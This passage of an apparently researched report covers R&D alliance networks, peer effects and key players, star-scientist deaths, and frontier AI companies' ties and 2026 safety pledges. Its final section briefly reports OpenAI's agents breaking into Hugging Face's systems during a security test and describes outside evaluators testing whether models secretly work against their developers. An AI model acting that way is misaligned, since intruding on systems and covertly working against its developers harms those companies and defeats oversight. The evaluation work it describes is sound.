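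| Using tax credits | 0.0128 (0.0069) | 0.0156 (0.0076) |

On the first set of estimates, if a firm produces 1,000 more units, each partner produces about 11 more and each rival about 19 fewer, before any further reactions. A firm's extra output raises the combined output of the others only if it has more than about 1.8 partners per rival, or 1.2 on the tax-credit estimates. The evidence is stronger for rivalry than for spillovers, and the spillover estimate in the tax-credit version is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The spillover estimate was slightly negative when the team did not compare each firm with itself over time.

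With spillovers this weak, long chains of partners matter little. A hub whose 60 partners have no other links would get back through them less than 1 per cent of any increase in its own effort. A firm's importance depends mostly on its size, its direct partners and its rivals. The bridge in the eleven-player example would have no special role.

In a 2014 working-paper version, König, Liu and Zenou identified key firms as those whose exit would reduce welfare the most. The published paper ranks firms by the research subsidy that would be best for welfare. The top-ranked firms do not necessarily have the largest market share, the most patents or the most central position in the network, because the best subsidy depends on both rivalry and spillovers. Market share mainly reflects rivalry, while patents and network position mainly reflect spillovers.

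The two rankings can differ. Losing a firm could do a lot of harm because it produces a great deal, even if an extra dollar of research there would mostly take sales from its rivals.

König, Liu and Zenou calculated that the best single subsidy rate for all firms would raise welfare by up to 4 per cent, while subsidies tailored to each firm would raise it by up to 80 per cent. Tailored rates should have some advantage, because a uniform rate also pays firms whose growth mainly displaces competitors. The size of the gap is harder to trust, because it comes from a model rather than an actual programme and assumes that the government knows every firm's costs, partners and rivals. The calculation subtracts the subsidies but not the economic cost of raising taxes to fund them. It also holds alliances fixed, although firms would have a strong reason to seek out partners with large subsidies.

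### Firms that transmit and firms that absorb

König, Liu and Zenou's estimates assume that every firm responds to its partners equally strongly. Trinh and Montoya-Blandón (2026) dropped this assumption in *Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation*. They studied 1,150 American firms with 5,576 links, counting two firms as linked if they traded at least one patent between 1980 and 2014. The outcome was research intensity (research spending divided by sales).

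The statistical method sorts firms into types by how they respond. About 34 per cent are "peer-driven". When the average research intensity of such a firm's partners rises by 10 per cent, its own rises by about 2.1 per cent. For the other 66 per cent, which are "self-driven", the rise is about 1.2 per cent. Self-driven firms react much more strongly to their own costs. When tax rules make research 1 per cent cheaper, their research intensity rises by about 9.5 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for peer-driven firms.

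Trinh and Montoya-Blandón call the effect that other firms' changes have on a firm its spillin, and the effect that its own changes have on others its spillout. They found that the firms best at absorbing their peers' research are rarely the best at transmitting their own. The estimates suggest why. When a self-driven firm and a peer-driven firm are each other's only partner, a 1 per cent fall in the self-driven firm's research costs leads it to raise its research intensity by 9.5 per cent and its partner to follow with about 2 per cent. The same fall in the peer-driven firm's costs leads it to add 2.2 per cent and its partner only 0.3 per cent. A government that wants a tax credit's effect to spread to other firms should therefore give the credit to the self-driven firm.

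A firm's position in the network also matters, because each firm responds to the average effort of its partners. A firm accounts for all of that average if it is a partner's only link, but only a tenth if the partner has ten. A change in costs therefore spreads most from a firm that reacts strongly to its own costs and has many partners that respond strongly to their peers and have few other links. Trinh and Montoya-Blandón report that the firms with the highest total spillout are often highly central and in high-tech sectors.

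The choice of partners can also distort such estimates, because some firms attract many partners for reasons that also lead them to do more research. When Trinh and Montoya-Blandón treated all firms as one type and ignored this, the estimated response to partners was 0.190. After they modelled how links form, it fell by about a sixth, to 0.157.

The study offers limited evidence about research alliances because its links are patent trades, which are not the same as shared laboratories. The model has no separate term for rivalry, so if two competitors that trade patents both increased their research for fear of falling behind, this would appear in the estimates as a peer effect. The analysis also treats 35 years of trades as one fixed network, so it cannot show whether a firm's research rose after its partner's did.

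### One prize

In all these studies, several firms can profit from research at the same time. The following invented example applies the same question to a race for one prize. Each of four firms makes the discovery at a rate of 1 per year, plus 0.25 for each of its links. Expected waits and chances of winning follow from these rates as in Loury's model. In the networks without a hub, the last two rows apply to any firm.

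| | No links | Star | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total discovery rate | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Expected wait in years | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Hub's chance of winning | 25% | 32% | 25% |
| Expected wait if the hub leaves | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The star's hub accounts for 32 per cent of the total rate, but if it leaves, the total falls by 45 per cent because each of the other firms also loses a link. The wait then rises from 0.18 to 0.33 years, compared with 0.25 years if an outer firm leaves. The complete network is faster than the star and depends less on any one firm.

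Here the firm with the most links is always the key player. Removing a firm with d links reduces the total rate by 1 + 0.5d, wherever its partners are in the network. Effort is fixed, so the removal affects no other firms beyond its direct partners.

Now suppose that each firm chooses its effort, taking its rivals' efforts as given. It pays half the square of its effort at the start and adds a quarter of its effort to each partner's discovery rate. The firms are patient and the prize is worth 5.33, so a firm without links chooses an effort of 1.

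| | No links | Star | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub's effort | 1 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Effort of each other firm | 1 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Expected wait in years | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Hub's chance of winning | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| Expected wait if the hub leaves | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The hub in this star works less than any other firm, whereas the centre of Ballester and colleagues' star works the most. The links are the same, but here each unit of the hub's effort speeds up three rivals, and only one firm can win. The agreements also save much less time than they do when effort is fixed. A complete network shortens the wait by 13 per cent instead of 43 per cent.

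The hub also becomes less important. If it leaves, the other three firms raise their efforts from 0.87 to 1.09, which makes up for part of the loss. The wait rises to 0.31 years, only slightly more than the 0.29 years if an outer firm left. A hub can therefore matter much less in a race for one prize than its links suggest, at least if its partners can increase their research in time. If they have already committed their budgets, the table with fixed effort is the better guide.

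### When partners can be replaced

All these calculations assume that links are fixed, that the network is known and that no firm finds a new partner after another leaves. If the star's three outer firms instead sign agreements with one another after the hub leaves, the expected wait with fixed effort falls from 0.33 to 0.22 years, which removes most of the delay caused by the hub's exit. The hub is hard to replace only if something prevents those agreements, such as the cost of a link or a lack of useful knowledge to exchange.

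In *Who is the Key Player?* (2020), Lee, Liu and colleagues tested the assumption on minor delinquency, such as smoking and skipping school, in a friendship network of 173 pupils at an American school. They first estimated how strongly friends influenced one another and what made two pupils likely to become friends. They then simulated removing each pupil in turn and letting the others form and drop friendships.

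Allowing new friendships changed the ranking little, and its correlation with the ranking for a fixed network was 0.92. Removing the key player lowered total delinquency by 7.4 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for the most delinquent pupil and 1.3 per cent for a pupil chosen at random. These are simulated results for one school. Fixed links may be a worse approximation for firms, because a company that loses its battery-testing partner would probably look for another with the same expertise, and pupils don't replace friends that way.

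Firms may also change partners in response to a policy that removes nobody. In Heydari and colleagues' model, for example, stronger firms accept weaker ones as partners once the weaker firms' productivity has risen. A ranking based on the old network would then be out of date. Firms can also leave the network. Ballester and colleagues suggest adding an earlier stage in which each player decides whether to take part. One departure could then make staying unprofitable for others, in which case the fixed-network index would understate the loss.

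It is much harder for a regulator than for a firm to know enough about the network. A firm can choose its best reply by observing only its own partners, but a regulator ranking the firms needs to know the whole network and the strength of the links. If a database recorded only A's agreement with B, the two would seem equally important, although losing A would reduce total effort by 2.91 and losing B by 1.78. König, Liu and Zenou could match only about 26 per cent of the firms in their alliance data to company accounts.

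Errors in the estimated strength of influence can also lead to the wrong choice of key player. When Lee and colleagues used a conventional estimate that ignored how friendships form, they picked someone whose removal lowered delinquency by 4.4 per cent instead of 7.4. Graham (2019) observes in *Network Data*, a survey of statistical methods, that most research on the effects of networks still treats the links as given, and considers this one reason its findings remain controversial.

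## Measured networks of firms and researchers

To rank firms by importance, a regulator would need a map of who works with whom. Researchers have drawn such maps from announcements of research alliances and the author lists of scientific papers. They can use the maps to check whether real networks contain hubs like those in the race simulations, and to follow what happens to others in the network when a prominent scientist suddenly dies.

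### Research alliances between firms

*The Rise and Fall of R&D Networks* (Tomasello, Napoletano and colleagues, 2013) reconstructs alliances among 9,499 firms from a commercial database of public announcements. Two firms are linked if they announced a joint venture or a looser research agreement. The database lists 8,835 alliances that involve manufacturing firms, which produce 11,827 links because every pair of firms in a larger consortium counts as linked. Firms seldom announce the end of an alliance, so the team assumed each lasted three years. Assuming average durations of one to five years gave similar patterns.

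The table shows the network over time. The tail exponent is the γ of the power law that best fits the partner counts of the most connected firms, so a lower value means more and larger hubs.

| Period | Firms in an average year | Share in the largest connected group | Partners per firm | Standard deviation | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–89 | 207 | 11% | 1.44 | 1.09 | 3.43 |
| 1990–93 | 1,529 | 51% | 2.25 | 3.77 | 2.36 |
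| 1994–97 | 2,846 | 54% | 2.40 | 4.75 | 2.30 |
| 1998–2001 | 1,358 | 37% | 1.91 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 2002–05 | 1,122 | 18% | 1.57 | 1.70 | 2.86 |
| 2006–09 | 1,069 | 22% | 1.47 | 1.42 | 2.92 |

The alliance network clearly has hubs. At its peak in 1994–97, the standard deviation of the number of partners per firm was twice the average. In the Barabási–Albert networks of the race simulations, the formula for the distribution of links gives a standard deviation of about 4, the same as the average. Relative to the average, links were therefore about twice as unequal in the alliance network at its peak as in the simulated networks, but about equally unequal by 2006–09. Tomasello, Tessone and Schweitzer (2016), in *A model of dynamic rewiring and knowledge exchange in R&D networks*, note that hubs in industries such as pharmaceuticals and computers can have more than a hundred partners at once, although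 firms form only 0.1 to 1 per cent of all possible alliances.

The real network was also less connected than the simulated ones, in which a chain of links connects every player to every other. Even at the peak, only 54 per cent of the firms with alliances belonged to the largest connected group, and by 2002–05 only 18 per cent did. If a practice spread only along alliances, the largest hub in that group could not have passed it to firms outside the group. The data exclude firms without alliances, so a hub could reach an even smaller share of the whole industry.

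In the alliance network of 1994–97, firms with more than 20 partners tended to work with moderately connected firms more than with other hubs, whereas the largest hubs in Barabási–Albert networks tend to be linked to one another. The alliance network had a dense core and a sparse periphery, and it was almost perfectly nested, with poorly connected firms sharing their partners with better-connected ones. Its nestedness was 0.999 on a scale from 0 for a random network to 1 for a fully nested one. König, Battiston and colleagues found this structure most efficient when links have an intermediate cost.

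To explain how the network grew, Tomasello and colleagues compared pairs of firms that formed alliances with pairs that did not. Firms tended to choose partners that already had many alliances and were similar to themselves. During the growth phase, they also favoured alliances that opened several independent routes to other firms, but this preference disappeared after 1997. If firms had simply allied with the best-connected firm, the hubs of the 1990s would not have grown as large as they did.

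The industries differed a good deal, although the paper describes the rise and fall as common to all of them. From 1994–97 to 2006–09, the computer hardware network shrank from 650 firms to 40, and the software network from 1,145 to 94. The pharmaceutical network fell from 617 firms to 461 and then recovered to 666, although it stayed more fragmented than before. A regulator's 1997 list of the computer industry's hubs would have been almost useless ten years later.

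Hubs also differ from other firms in how often they form alliances. *Modeling the formation of R&D alliances* (Tomasello, Burkholz and Schweitzer, 2017) used a wider version of the database that includes universities and investors, with 14,561 organisations and 14,829 alliances. Two-partner alliances made up 93 per cent of the total. The most active organisation took part in roughly 500 times as many alliances as the median one, which was among the least active. These differences were stable over time, so the paper treats a firm's activity as a lasting trait. This fits theories that attribute hubs to unequal ability at least as well as theories that attribute them to an early start.

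### Whether hubs need a power law

Earlier studies of alliances disagreed about how links are distributed among firms. Some found a power law, and others found an exponential distribution, in which very large hubs almost never occur. Tomasello and colleagues could not reject a power law for the best-connected firms in any period or industry, but a different skewed distribution might fit as well or better.

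Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, compared how well a power law and other distributions fit the number of links per node in nearly 1,000 networks from many fields. Only 4 per cent met their strictest criteria for a power law. For most networks, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of links follows a bell curve, fitted as well or better.

Several replies argued that these criteria were too strict. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) cites work by Voitalov and colleagues, who required a power law only among well-connected players, allowed any pattern among the rest, and concluded that scale-free networks are not rare. The paper itself uses a method from physics, extracting smaller networks by selecting points at random and checking whether the distribution of links changes with size as it should in a scale-free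 network. Many real networks passed. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) notes that part of a scale-free network does not usually follow an exact power law itself. This problem also affects alliance data, because a database of announced alliances covers only part of the full network, and the shape of that part is not enough to determine the shape of the whole.

Much of this dispute is about how closely a network must follow the formula to deserve the name. A calculation with 1,000 players shows that the race results do not depend on the answer. It assumes a mean of 4 links per player and a standard deviation of 4. Under the Barabási–Albert power law, about 14 players have at least 20 links, and the largest hub has 60 to 80. Under a log-normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, about 9 players have at least 20 links, and the largest hub has about 37. In the early race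 with a disaster probability of 0.5, a SAFE hub with 37 links, half of them to SAFE players, earns about 977 per round. A neighbour with two links earns at most 151, so it still copies the hub.

Strong inequality is therefore enough for hubs to attract imitators. Santos and colleagues' cooperation games are consistent with this, since cooperation increased gradually as links became more unequal. The exact formula probably matters less than whether the hubs reach the rest of the network and whether they are linked to one another. In both respects, the alliance network was less favourable than the simulated ones. Alliances are collaboration links, so we cannot infer from them whether the networks of rivalry and imitation have hubs.

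### Clustering, reach and patents

Some studies have tested whether the shape of a collaboration network affects how much its members invent. Schilling and Phelps (2007), in *Interfirm Collaboration Networks*, followed the patents of 1,106 firms in 11 industry networks. The data supported their prediction that firms patent more in networks that combine high clustering with high reach (short paths to many other firms). Clustering helps partners communicate and trust one another, and reach brings in knowledge that a close group does not have.

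A single link can be enough to give a network both properties. Suppose ten firms form two groups of five, and each firm is linked to all the others in its group. Average clustering is 1, but no firm can learn anything from the other group. If a firm in one group signs an agreement with a firm in the other, all ten firms are within three steps of one another, and average clustering falls only to 0.92.

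*Small Worlds and Regional Innovation* (Fleming, King and Juda, 2007) found less support for clustering among inventors. It linked inventors who had shared a patent, compared regions of the United States, and found no evidence that regions produced more when they combined close groups with occasional outside links. Shorter paths between inventors and larger connected groups were associated with more innovation. The two studies agree about reach but not about clustering, perhaps because firms in an alliance need trust more than inventors who already work for the same company do.

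Neither result shows that links cause inventions. Firms may form more alliances when their industry has many promising ideas, and they would then patent more even without the alliances. Graham's objection to studies that take the network as given applies here. Schilling and Phelps also measured clustering and reach for whole industries, so their 1,106 firms provide only 11 networks to compare, each observed repeatedly. *Technology Shocks, Alliances, and Organizational Fields* points out that nearly all such research assumes that firms find partners in their own or closely related industries. If many alliances cross industry boundaries, measuring each industry's network separately will understate some firms' reach.

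### When a star scientist dies

Co-authorship networks are much larger than alliance networks. In *The structure of scientific collaboration networks* (2001), the physicist Mark Newman linked scientists who had written a paper together. His largest network covered about 1.5 million biomedical authors over five years. They had 18 co-authors each on average, and more than 90 per cent of them belonged to one connected group, in which the average distance between two scientists was under five steps. The number of co-authors varied widely, but very high numbers were rarer than a pure power law would predict. Newman also found that well-connected scientists tend to write with other well-connected scientists. An influential biomedical researcher could therefore reach most of the field, like a hub in the race simulations but unlike a hub in the 2005 alliance network.

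A scientist's number of co-authors is a poor measure of influence, however, because a single paper with 101 authors gives each of them 100 links. A better test is what happens when a scientist leaves the network for reasons unrelated to anyone's research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) ran this test in *Superstar Extinction*, using the sudden deaths of eminent American life scientists.

The study began with 10,349 elite scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The team identified 5,267 of their co-authors who held posts at American medical schools, an average of 47 for each scientist who died. The team matched nearly all of these co-authors with similar scientists whose own eminent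 co-author was still alive, and compared how the two groups' output changed. They measured output as the number of articles, weighted by how often other work cites the journal.

After a star's death, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2 per cent relative to the comparison group. The decline was smaller but still significant when papers written with the star were excluded. The gap took three or four years to become statistically significant, then kept widening, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of recovery. They put the lasting decline at 5 to 8 per cent. For 47 co-authors, that equals losing the work of two to four people, in addition to the star's own.

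The team then looked for the reason. If the co-authors had mainly lost a skilled member of a current project, those who worked with the star most often or most recently should have suffered most. They did lose somewhat more, but the differences were small and not significant. Most of the collaborations were already dormant, and the last joint paper was nine years old on average. Co-authors also did not suffer more when the star had close ties to the committees that award government grants.

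The star's position in the network made no clear difference either. The team measured how often the shortest path between two elite scientists ran through each star. Co-authors of the most central quarter of stars lost somewhat more than other co-authors, but the difference could have been due to chance. Losses were larger for co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's and for those whose star had been heavily cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

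This study is the best evidence for the assumption in key-player models that losing one person lowers the output of many others. It gives less support to the idea that the effect depends on the person's place in the network. A link to someone with the same interests seems to matter more than a link to someone well connected, and a map that draws all links alike would miss this. But all the stars were elite scientists, so the comparison covers a narrow range of positions and cannot show how much less an ordinary scientist's death would have mattered.

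A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), followed fields instead of co-authors. It examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some after a long illness. For each star, the researchers found the small subfields in which the star had recently published, using software that compares articles' titles, abstracts and keywords. They then compared these subfields with similar ones whose stars had survived.

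After the star's death, collaborators published less in the subfield, as in the previous finding, but scientists who had never worked with the star published more. Their output rose by 8 per cent on average, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in the blog post *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015). The new articles came mainly from people who had worked in other fields, not from the star's established competitors. These articles drew on a different body of research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

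Most newcomers arrived in fields that had lost an especially accomplished star, which suggests that they had been reluctant to challenge such a person. The stars themselves do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Fewer newcomers came where the star's collaborators formed a tight-knit group or held positions that let them limit access to funding and publication, so a star's influence may persist in those fields after the star is gone.

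A prominent scientist can thus be pivotal both by making collaborators more productive and by discouraging people with other approaches. Models that remove a player and recalculate everyone else's effort capture the loss among collaborators, but they leave out newcomers, who were not in the original network. The 2019 study warns against applying its results to fields such as high-energy physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work. Newcomers would find it much harder to enter such a field, even after its leading figure had gone.

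### When fewer links help

Easy communication among scientists can keep a field on one path, just as an admired scientist can. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His simulated researchers choose between an established method and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the method that currently looks better, sees the results of the researchers they are linked to, and updates their beliefs. Researchers who could all see one another's results agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the wrong method than researchers in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results.

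In an invented example, five laboratories are testing a new battery material that works in 60 per cent of trials, while the old one works in 50 per cent. They know only that the new material's rate is either 60 or 40 per cent, and they consider 60 twice as likely. Each success multiplies those odds by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A laboratory that sees at least two more failures than successes therefore returns to the old material.

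Suppose each laboratory runs one trial. If all five share their results, they all give up when four or five trials fail, which has a probability of 8.7 per cent. After that nobody tests the new material, so nobody discovers the mistake. In a ring, each laboratory sees three results and gives up only if all three are failures. All five give up only if every trial fails, which has a probability of 1 per cent. In most other cases at least one laboratory continues, and its later results can persuade its neighbours to resume testing.

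In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated problem-solvers looking for good combinations of many interacting choices. Each copied a neighbour's solution if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. Networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon had the same solution and stopped exploring alternatives.

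In the alliance model of Tomasello, Tessone and Schweitzer, each simulated firm has one partner at a time, and partners' knowledge becomes more alike the longer they work together. Firms explore the most ground when they change partners at an intermediate rate. If they rarely change, partners soon have little left to teach each other. The model assumes that exploring more ground is good in itself, so it cannot show whether the firms would find anything valuable.

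Experiments with people have given mixed results. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best spot on a hidden landscape. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better, even though the problem was of a kind expected to favour slow networks. Unlike Lazer and Friedman's simulated problem-solvers, people chose whether to copy or explore depending on the network and what they stood to gain. But Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), found that partly connected groups did better than fully connected ones on a task that rewarded combining separate discoveries. Fully connected groups tended to settle on one line of work, which left them without different discoveries to combine.

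The benefit of fewer links also seems to depend on how hard it is to tell good methods from bad. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that Zollman's result holds mainly when the methods are nearly equal, the evidence is thin and the community is small. The battery example follows the same pattern. If each laboratory ran 20 trials instead of one, the chance that five laboratories sharing everything would all give up after the first round would fall from 8.7 to about 1.7 per cent.

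In Dasaratha's model, an industry loses a great deal because its firms share too little, and Schilling and Phelps found more patents where firms had greater reach, so the case for fewer links is not a general argument for secrecy. It is strongest early in a race, when several approaches look promising and a few discouraging results could end work on the best one. Once the evidence clearly favours one approach, slow communication mainly delays the firms that have not heard about it.

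### Who writes AI papers with whom

In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues found that China and the US had led AI research since 2000. Joint papers had become more common but were still relatively rare. Among similar papers, those with authors from both countries had more impact than those from either country alone. Scientists who moved from one country to the other often kept writing with colleagues they had left behind, so migration creates collaborations between two states that increasingly see each other as rivals.

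Companies have also become more central. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. A company that co-writes papers with researchers at many universities can influence which methods they learn and which problems they consider worth studying.

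This could narrow the range of approaches, as in the models of dense communication. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) that the variety of topics in AI papers had stopped growing, and that work involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic work. Companies concentrated on deep learning, which needs a lot of data and computing power. The study does not show that links to companies caused the narrowing, because deep learning was also producing the best results and might have attracted researchers anyway.

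These measurements largely predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Co-authorship data also cover only published work, and a company in a close race has good reason not to publish its most valuable findings. A laboratory could therefore look marginal in a co-authorship network of AI papers even if its rivals follow its products closely.

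## Frontier AI companies as a network

Even when AI companies keep their most valuable findings out of journals, regulators' reports and stock-market filings record many of their ties. The companies buy computing power from one another, own shares in one another and admit some of the same outside evaluators. A rough test of their influence on one another came in the second half of 2026, when one developer made a public safety commitment and a rival promised to match it.

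### Developers and their suppliers

About a dozen companies develop the most capable AI models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI also rent out computing power from their data centres. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia and Broadcom design chips and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

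*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. It draws on internal documents that the FTC used its legal powers to obtain. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion, according to public reports. The investors received equity and a share of revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a say in decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services, which FTC staff called "circular spending".

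Knowledge moved along these links too. To varying degrees, the developers received cheaper computing power, and the investors received intellectual property and data on the models' performance. The partners could also place engineers in each other's companies, share training data and design chips together. All three investors develop their own AI models, as the FTC noted when it released the report, so they could use what they learned to compete with their partners. The documents date from September 2024 or earlier, and the staff combined or anonymised some details to protect trade secrets.

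Anthropic disclosed later deals in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The table combines figures from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

| Supplier | Anthropic's spending commitment | Share of the total listed | Develops rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 26% | Yes |
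| Google | $111 billion | 24% | Yes |
| Amazon | $110 billion | 24% | Yes |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | 19% | No |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | 7% | Yes |

About four fifths of this money would go to Anthropic's competitors. The Amazon agreement runs for ten years and averages $11 billion a year, while SpaceXAI will charge about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once it has delivered all the capacity. In May, the monthly charge was $1.25 billion and either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. SpaceX also disclosed in the filing that it was training its own model, Grok 5, in one of the data centres where it rents capacity to Anthropic.

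### Sorting the links

Most of these ties fit one of the three kinds of link used in models of races, but two companies often have several ties at once.

| Tie | Example | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Selling similar models | OpenAI and Anthropic | Competition |
| Renting computing power | Anthropic and SpaceXAI | Collaboration |
| Exchanging engineers or data | Partners in the FTC study | Collaboration |
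| Owning shares | Google in Anthropic | Collaboration, with weaker rivalry |
| Adopting a rival's safety practice | OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic | Imitation, if the rival's example caused it |
| Using the same evaluator | METR at OpenAI and Anthropic | Depends on what the evaluator passes on |

Staff who change employers can create collaboration or imitation links. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI and brought technical knowledge and working habits with them. The FTC study covers a small part of this movement, the engineers whom partners exchange under contract.

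Most of the race models leave out share ownership, which gives an investor part of a rival's winnings and so reduces what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A rough calculation suggests that a small stake makes the investor only slightly more inclined to develop safely. In Han and colleagues' two-player race for a large prize, with UNSAFE development 1.5 times as fast as SAFE, suppose one player owns 10 per cent of the other. The probability of disaster above which SAFE is risk-dominant for the investor then falls from 0.78 to 0.75. The other player's incentives stay the same, because it gives up a tenth of its winnings whatever it does. Stakes also need not bring control. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, whose founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, as Mowshowitz explains.

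### Which results carry over

Cimpeanu and colleagues found that hubs made a difference in simulated networks of 1,000 players with an average of four rivals each. If a dozen developers all compete for the same customers, each has 11 rivals and none is a hub. The simulations therefore give little reason to expect one careful company to change the others' behaviour through its position in the network.

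The collaboration network is also small, and much denser than most research networks. Among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the documents above show a supply link between five of the 15 possible pairs. In the research alliances that Tomasello and colleagues measured, firms formed at most 1 per cent of the possible links. No two of the six AI companies are more than three steps apart. Anthropic appears to be the best connected, with four of the five links, partly because it has published its contracts. A similar filing from OpenAI might show as many.

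With so few players, the exact distribution of links and averages over hundreds of simulated runs hardly matter. One company's decision can change the outcome, and its rivals will try to anticipate that decision. Models of strategic choice, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, therefore fit better than models in which players copy a randomly chosen neighbour. Han and colleagues' N-player race would leave almost no room for SAFE behaviour to spread without help when about a dozen developers compete for one large prize.

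The main thing missing from all these models is a supplier that is a hub but does not compete in the race. TSMC makes advanced chips for several AI developers but sells no rival to ChatGPT or Claude. It has no reason to copy a developer's safety practices and cannot win the developers' race, but it can affect how fast they all move. The key-player calculations come closest to describing this role, and here, too, much depends on whether others could replace the supplier.

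### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI development if necessary. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, and that Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company.

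That month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress so that safety research could catch up. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the call for a slower pace.

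Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed three days later and suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The others could still slow down despite his disagreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium with restraint, a company that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits. If Meta is behind, its refusal to slow down now is consistent with that equilibrium. It is less clear what Meta would do after catching up.

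On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but is voluntary and has no legal force. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest suppliers of computing power, did not sign.

### From pledges to conduct

OpenAI took its first concrete step on 16 November, when it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with four outside organisations. The table draws on that announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

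| Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months testing whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview |
| METR | Look for undesired behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance |
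| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements change what outsiders can see, but they fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo did obtain a useful limit on what OpenAI can cut from its reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect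 its conclusions.

Anthropic also opened itself to outside scrutiny, though this began before Amodei's pledge. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimates ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, and that METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems that help with the research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators the company had promised.

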